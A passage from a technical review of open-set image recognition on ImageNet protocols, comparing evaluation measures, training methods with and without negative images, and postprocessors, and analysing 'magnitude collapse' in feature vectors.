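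The reject-class network's low OOSA comes from the threshold and doesn't mean that the network is bad at telling known images from unknown ones. At an FPR of 0.1, its CCR was 0.558, which would have given it an OSA of about 0.78. In validation, the negatives stand in for the unknowns. The network was trained to give negatives very low scores, so a low threshold probably looked ideal in validation but then let in many of the unknown animals. For plain softmax, the negatives were as new as the unknowns, so they were a more realistic substitute. Anyone deploying a network with a reject class runs this risk, and AUOSCR cannot detect it. A better set of validation images might fix the problem without retraining.

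An experiment by Cruz and colleagues also shows how much OOSA depends on the substitute unknowns. They chose thresholds using the Easy set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and tested on the Hard set. With one large transformer, their own acceptance score, PostMax, had a better AUROC than the top softmax score (0.77 against 0.73) but a worse OOSA (0.634 against 0.673).

Not all researchers elsewhere have adopted OOSA. In *SmoothOperator* (October 2026), Bahavan, Xia and colleagues use "OSCR" to mean the area under the curve rather than the curve, and they also report the CCR at an FPR of 0.05. They decline to use OOSA because it needs a validation set with substitute unknowns, often from another dataset, and a threshold chosen that way may have little to do with the boundary between the known and unknown classes being tested. Their concern is reasonable, and the P2 result suggests that even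 substitutes from the same dataset can mislead. But they also used images from other datasets as substitute unknowns when they tuned their method. And to compute the CCR at an FPR of 0.05, they set the threshold using the test unknowns, which is the practice Cruz and colleagues objected to.

The CCR at an FPR fixed in advance for the application is the most directly useful figure for choosing a method, provided that it is measured with enough unknown images. OOSA also shows whether the operator could have found a good threshold beforehand.

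### Deciding when to stop training

Researchers also need a measure during training, to decide which epoch's network to keep (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy on the known classes ignores rejection, and the unknown classes are off limits. Palechor and colleagues therefore proposed a validation confidence, γ, which uses known and negative images:

γ⁺ = the average softmax score of the correct class, over known images

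γ⁻ = the average of 1 − (top score among the known classes) + 1/K, over negative images

γ = (γ⁺ + γ⁻) / 2.

The term 1/K is included because the top score of a network without a reject class cannot fall below 1/K. With a reject class, the top score can approach zero, so the term is omitted. In both cases, γ is 1 for a perfect network.

For example, suppose a network has four known classes and no reject class. Two known images give their correct classes scores of 0.9 and 0.5, so γ⁺ is 0.7. Two negative images have top scores of 0.4 and 0.8, which contribute 0.85 and 0.45, so γ⁻ is 0.65. The validation confidence is the mean of γ⁺ and γ⁻, 0.675. Looking at γ⁺ and γ⁻ separately can reveal a network that improves on known images while growing too confident about negatives.

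Early in training with plain softmax, all scores are low, which makes γ⁻ high. As training continues, the scores rise for all inputs, including the negatives, and γ starts to fall long before the network has finished learning the known classes. On P1, selecting the epoch by γ gave epoch 20 out of 120. Compared with the final network, this raised the CCR at an FPR of 0.01 from 0.326 to 0.543 but lowered the closed-set accuracy from 0.678 to 0.667.

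Palechor and colleagues concluded that γ suits networks trained with negatives but not plain softmax. That conclusion seems harsh on P1, where many operators would give up one point of accuracy for 22 points of CCR at a strict threshold. The P2 results support it better. Selecting the epoch by γ gave epoch 39 for plain softmax, which lowered the CCR at 0.01 from 0.189 to 0.134 and the accuracy from 0.683 to 0.659. For EOS on P1, it gave epoch 105, which raised the CCR from 0.409 to 0.535 and the accuracy from 0.684 to 0.694.

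Bisgin and colleagues stopped using γ in 2024 because they had found no validation measure that worked for every training method, and using a different one for each would have made the comparison less fair. Instead, they always kept the network from epoch 120, and reported that they had never seen much overfitting. Van den Bergh and colleagues used γ again in 2026, but for methods that train without negatives, they computed it only on known images because including negatives had given unreliable results.

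These choices make it risky to compare numbers across the papers. On P1, picking a different epoch of the same plain softmax run changed the CCR at an FPR of 0.01 by 0.217, more than twice the gap between OpenMax and maximum-logit scoring at that FPR.

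## Training and comparing methods on the protocols

Günther's group has used the protocols in three comparisons of methods, published in 2022, 2024 and 2026. In the first two, EOS performed better than a reject class, though neither helped much in rejecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones. In the third, the reject class performed better once the top softmax score was replaced by a postprocessor, which computes a new acceptance score from the outputs of a trained network.

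### Three training recipes

Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, separately with plain softmax, a reject class and EOS on each protocol. They trained every network for 120 epochs and used the top softmax score as the acceptance score.

On P1, where the unknown classes look nothing like dogs, much of EOS's gain over plain softmax depended on when training stopped. At an FPR of 0.1, EOS raised the CCR from 0.549 to 0.667. Choosing the epoch by validation confidence shrank the gain from 12 points to 2, with softmax at 0.664 and EOS at 0.683. EOS may have helped mostly by preventing overconfidence, which stopping early also does.

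On P3, the gain was small even at the last epoch, from 0.540 to 0.568. Palechor and colleagues concluded from P2 and P3 that neither EOS nor the reject class was ready for real use.

### Fifteen combinations in 2024

Bisgin and colleagues combined the same three recipes with five acceptance scores. Their softmax and EOS results with the top softmax score are nearly identical to the earlier ones, so they probably reused the same networks, in which case the agreement is not a replication.

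They reported negative and unknown classes separately. These are the CCRs at an FPR of 0.1 with the top softmax score:

| Protocol | Images to reject | Plain softmax | Reject class | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Negative | 0.441 | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| P1 | Unknown | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| P2 | Negative | 0.339 | 0.468 | 0.606 |
| P2 | Unknown | 0.440 | 0.397 | 0.476 |
| P3 | Negative | 0.433 | 0.558 | 0.656 |
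| P3 | Unknown | 0.540 | 0.549 | 0.568 |

On P3, EOS gains 22 points against negatives and only 3 against unknowns. The negative test images are new images of classes the network saw in training, and most of what it learned about rejecting those classes did not carry over to others. EOS is a good choice when you know in advance what the system will have to reject, and Bisgin and colleagues recommend it for that case.

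Besides the top softmax score, they tested four other methods:

- The maximum logit keeps the information about overall size that softmax discards.
- OpenMax measures the angle between an image's features and the average features of a class, and shifts part of the class's logit to an extra "unknown" output if the angle is unusually large.
- The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) estimates where each class ends from the distances between its training images and the nearest images of other classes.
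- PROSER trains the network further, using artificial negatives that it makes by blending the internal features of two known classes.

Some of these methods helped on P1. EOS with PROSER had the highest CCR at an FPR of 0.1 (0.687) and the highest closed-set accuracy (0.701). On the EOS network, EVM had a CCR of only 0.031 at an FPR of 0.01, compared with 0.408 for the maximum softmax score. Bisgin and colleagues had tuned EVM on negatives, and they suspect the settings transferred poorly to unknowns.

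On P3, all fifteen combinations had CCRs between 0.518 and 0.574 at an FPR of 0.1. None clearly beat thresholding the softmax score.

Bisgin and colleagues also advised against the reject class, calling it inferior to EOS "throughout". That is slightly too strong, since the reject class scored higher with EVM on P2, 0.449 to 0.423. A bigger problem is that the two methods weighted negatives very differently. With the reject class, all 98,202 negative training images on P3 together had only as much influence as one known class of about 1,000 images. In EOS training, each negative image counted as much as a known one. The comparison therefore varied both the loss function and the weighting. Palechor and colleagues had already suspected that the balancing was too drastic, and Bisgin and colleagues left intermediate weights to future work.

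### Five training methods and five scores in 2026

Van den Bergh and colleagues tested every combination of five training methods and five acceptance scores on CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and the three ImageNet protocols. Two of the training methods, plain softmax and ARPL (adversarial reciprocal points learning), use no negatives. For each class, ARPL learns one point in feature space that represents everything outside the class, and trains the network to place the class's own images away from that point.

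The reject class, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere are the other three methods, and they use negatives. Outlier Exposure stands in for EOS, which it closely resembles. Objectosphere adds two penalties to EOS. One is on the squared length of a negative image's feature vector, and the other applies to any known image whose feature vector has a squared length below a set minimum.

The acceptance scores were the top softmax score, the maximum logit, OpenMax and two newer methods from Günther and his co-authors. PostMax, by Cruz and colleagues, divides the top logit by the length of the feature vector and converts the result to a probability using a distribution fitted to correctly classified training images. GHOST, by Rabinowitz and colleagues, records the mean and standard deviation of every feature for each class. It adds up how many standard deviations an image's features lie from the means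 of its predicted class, and divides the top logit by that total. Two images with a top logit of 12 and totals of 2 and 6 would have GHOST scores of 6 and 2, respectively.

On the small benchmarks, negatives helped a lot. On CIFAR+50 with softmax scores, the reject class raised the AUOSCR by 5.9 points, from 0.904 to 0.963, and Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere both reached 0.962. But ARPL gained only 0.2 points.

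P3 gave a very different picture. These are the AUOSCRs on its unknown classes:

| Training | Top softmax | Maximum logit | OpenMax | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.789 | 0.788 |
| ARPL | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| Reject class | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.797 | 0.796 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.778 |
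| Objectosphere | 0.781 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.783 |

With softmax scores, Outlier Exposure performs slightly worse than the plain network, although it trained on nearly 100,000 extra images. PostMax improves the three methods in the upper rows and makes the bottom two worse.

Plain softmax and ARPL, the two methods trained without negatives, gain almost the same amount from a given postprocessor. On P1, for example, GHOST adds 1.5 points to both. An engineer choosing between these two methods can therefore choose the postprocessor separately, but not when training with Outlier Exposure or Objectosphere.

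### Magnitude collapse

Van den Bergh and colleagues report that Wang, Vaze and Han (2025) also found that Outlier Exposure does poorly at large scale. Wang, Vaze and Han attributed this to the data, suggesting that the negatives may have too little in common with the unknown classes, or the unknown classes too much in common with the known ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues instead attribute it to how the loss function interacts with negatives that resemble known classes, and call the result magnitude collapse.

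If the final layer has no constant terms, every logit is proportional to the length, or magnitude, of the feature vector. For example, logits of 6, 3 and 0 give a top softmax score of 0.95. Shrinking the feature vector to a tenth of its length, without changing its direction, reduces the logits to 0.6, 0.3 and 0 and the top score to 0.44.

EOS and Outlier Exposure train the network to give negative images equal scores for all known classes, and a simple way to do this is to make their feature vectors short. Dhamija and colleagues designed EOS with this in mind. It works well as long as the network can tell negatives from known images. If a known class looks much like a negative one, the network computes similar features for both, so shrinking the negative features also shrinks those of the known class. Images of that class then get low scores that overlap with those of unknown images, and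 they are easier to confuse with other known classes. A postprocessor can't restore the difference because it only has the shrunken features.

A reject class has the opposite effect. The network has to give a negative image a score near 1 for the extra output, so that output's logit must be much larger than the others. With the 152 outputs of P3, a lead of about 7.2 over the other logits guarantees a score of 0.9, while a lead below 2.2 is always too small to reach it. Training also keeps the weights of the final layer small, so the network needs reasonably long feature vectors to produce a large enough lead.

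Van den Bergh and colleagues tested the explanation on their benchmark of handwritten characters (EMNIST), where some negative letters look like a 1 or a 9. Under Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, the features of both digits moved toward zero. The next table gives the share of each digit's images that the system accepted and named correctly at the threshold chosen in validation, with ranges covering the five acceptance scores.

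| Digit | Plain softmax | ARPL | Reject class | Outlier Exposure | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1–97.6% | 86.7–96.9% | 67.0–94.8% | 65.7–86.6% | 58.1–88.7% |
| 9 | 89.5–91.9% | 89.5–92.2% | 92.4–95.6% | 94.2–97.2% | 93.6–95.3% |
| Others | 86.7–97.9% | 83.8–98.0% | 95.2–99.5% | 96.7–99.8% | 97.7–99.6% |

The results for the digit 1 mostly fit the explanation. Even with the best acceptance score, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere lose far more 1s than plain softmax. But the reject class also drops to 67.0% with its worst score. It recovers to 94.8% with a better score, which suggests that its features still contain the information needed to recognise a 1. The paper's text omits the 67.0% result and gives a range of 83.8% to 98% for all methods that do not shrink features.

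The digit 9 fits this pattern less well. Its features also shrank, yet Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere recognised more 9s than plain softmax did, so shorter features evidently don't always lead to worse results.

The ImageNet evidence is correlational. On P3, with the methods that shrink features, known classes with shorter features tended to have lower CCRs, and feature length explained up to 38% of the variation between classes. On the CIFAR benchmarks, it explained up to 80%, yet the same methods did very well there. So a strong correlation does not by itself show that the shrinkage did harm.

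### Why the reject class moved ahead

Several things changed between the 2024 and 2026 studies:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of negatives relative to known images on P3, reject class | 1/151 | 0.64, going by the published formula |
| The same for EOS or Outlier Exposure | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating the network's weights) | Adam | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
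| Network kept | Last epoch | Chosen by validation confidence |
| Postprocessors | Maximum logit, OpenMax, EVM, PROSER | Maximum logit, OpenMax, PostMax, GHOST |

In the 2026 paper, the loss for the reject class has no class weights, and the paper does not discuss this difference from 2024. This may be the most important change, but it needs to be checked in the published code.

No experiment in these studies changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Still, comparing the two years under the same acceptance score narrows things down. These are CCRs on unknown classes at an FPR of 0.1, using the top softmax score:

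| Protocol | Reject class, 2024 | EOS, 2024 | Reject class, 2026 | Outlier Exposure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.776 |
| P2 | 0.397 | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| P3 | 0.549 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 0.669 |

In 2024 the reject class was 12 points behind on P1 and 8 points behind on P2, but by 2026 the two methods were about level. New postprocessors cannot explain the change, because both comparisons used softmax scores. The class weights are probably the main cause, but the new optimiser and the choice of epoch could also have contributed.

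Postprocessing puts the reject class ahead. On P3, PostMax raises its CCR at an FPR of 0.1 to 0.691, while the best result for Outlier Exposure is 0.673. With softmax scores, however, the reject class had an AUOSCR of 0.778 on P3, below the baseline's 0.781, and it avoids this loss only when combined with another acceptance score. This limits the argument that Van den Bergh and colleagues make against Wang, Vaze and Han, which is that the data can't be the whole problem because the reject class used the same data without performing worse.

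It isn't clear why PostMax helps here. Cruz and colleagues divided by feature length because large pretrained networks often gave unknown images longer features than known ones. In the plain and reject-class networks of 2026, unknown images had shorter features, as in the small networks of 2018, so dividing by length should have removed a useful clue. Yet the results improved. Perhaps the direction of the features, which is most of what remains after the division, separates the classes better than the top logit does.

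Training also improved the baseline. On P3 the closed-set accuracy of the plain network rose from 0.777 in 2024 to 0.857 in 2026, and its CCR at an FPR of 0.1 rose from 0.540 to 0.649. This CCR is higher than that of any of the fifteen combinations from 2024. Vaze and colleagues had seen the same effect on TinyImageNet.

### How large the advantage is

The reject class has only a small lead on P3. With PostMax it reaches an AUOSCR of 0.797, compared with 0.793 for ARPL and 0.789 for plain softmax, both without negatives. Van den Bergh and colleagues repeated their main experiments only on CIFAR, with five trials each, and report a single run per method on ImageNet. The 0.4-point lead over ARPL could therefore easily be chance, as could the 0.4 points by which Outlier Exposure falls below the baseline.

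The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. At an FPR of 0.1 on P3 with softmax scores, Outlier Exposure beats plain softmax, 0.669 to 0.649. At an FPR of 0.01, Objectosphere with softmax scores has the best result of all 25 combinations, 0.266, while the reject class with PostMax gets 0.235. Outlier Exposure also separates known from unknown images on P3 better than plain softmax does, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.864. Its lower AUOSCR seems to come from classifying known images less accurately (0.846 against 0.857), which matters most at lenient thresholds. The P3 results give an operator with a strict threshold little reason to avoid these methods.

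The evidence for the reject class is stronger on P2. With GHOST, it has a CCR of 0.401 at an FPR of 0.01, compared with 0.345 for ARPL and 0.303 for plain softmax. It also classifies the known dogs more accurately than plain softmax (0.769 against 0.740), perhaps because it learns finer distinctions from the negatives, which are other hunting dogs.

Choosing a threshold is harder. With softmax scores on P3, the reject class has an OOSA of only 0.707, against 0.782 for plain softmax. The same network would have scored about 0.78 at an FPR of 0.1, so the low score is mainly due to the threshold. As on P2, a threshold set on negatives that the network was trained to reject seems to transfer badly to unknown classes. PostMax raises the reject class's OOSA to 0.794, but plain softmax with PostMax gets 0.791 without negatives. On P2, ARPL with GHOST has the highest OOSA, 0.805, while the reject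 class reaches at most 0.797. On these two protocols, the reject class therefore brings little or no gain when the threshold has to be set on the training negatives.

Van den Bergh and colleagues trained Swin-B, a transformer, on P2 for 300 epochs to check that the findings did not depend on ResNet-50. The reject class with PostMax or GHOST again did best, and Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere again had trouble, mostly in OOSA, so the findings are less likely to be specific to ResNet-50. But ARPL, the closest competitor, trained unstably on the transformer and lost much of its accuracy, so the check doesn't settle whether the reject class is better than ARPL.

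### Whether small benchmarks predict the results

Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that small tests with negatives do not predict performance at large scale. The evidence is good for Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, which gained more than 5 points on CIFAR+50 but showed a slight loss or a tie on P3. The ranking of acceptance scores also changed. For the plain network on CIFAR+50, the maximum logit was best, with an AUOSCR of 0.925, and GHOST was worst at 0.900. On P3, GHOST reached 0.788 and the maximum logit 0.779.

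Other results carried over. The reject class had the highest AUOSCR on both CIFAR+50 and P3, and ARPL was slightly better than plain softmax on both. The handwriting benchmark is also small, yet it reproduced the shrinking features because its negatives included letters that look like digits. The similarity between negative and known classes may matter more than the size of the benchmark. Testing this would require two large protocols with the same known classes, one with similar negatives and one with dissimilar ones. P1 and P3 can't be used for this because their known classes also differ.
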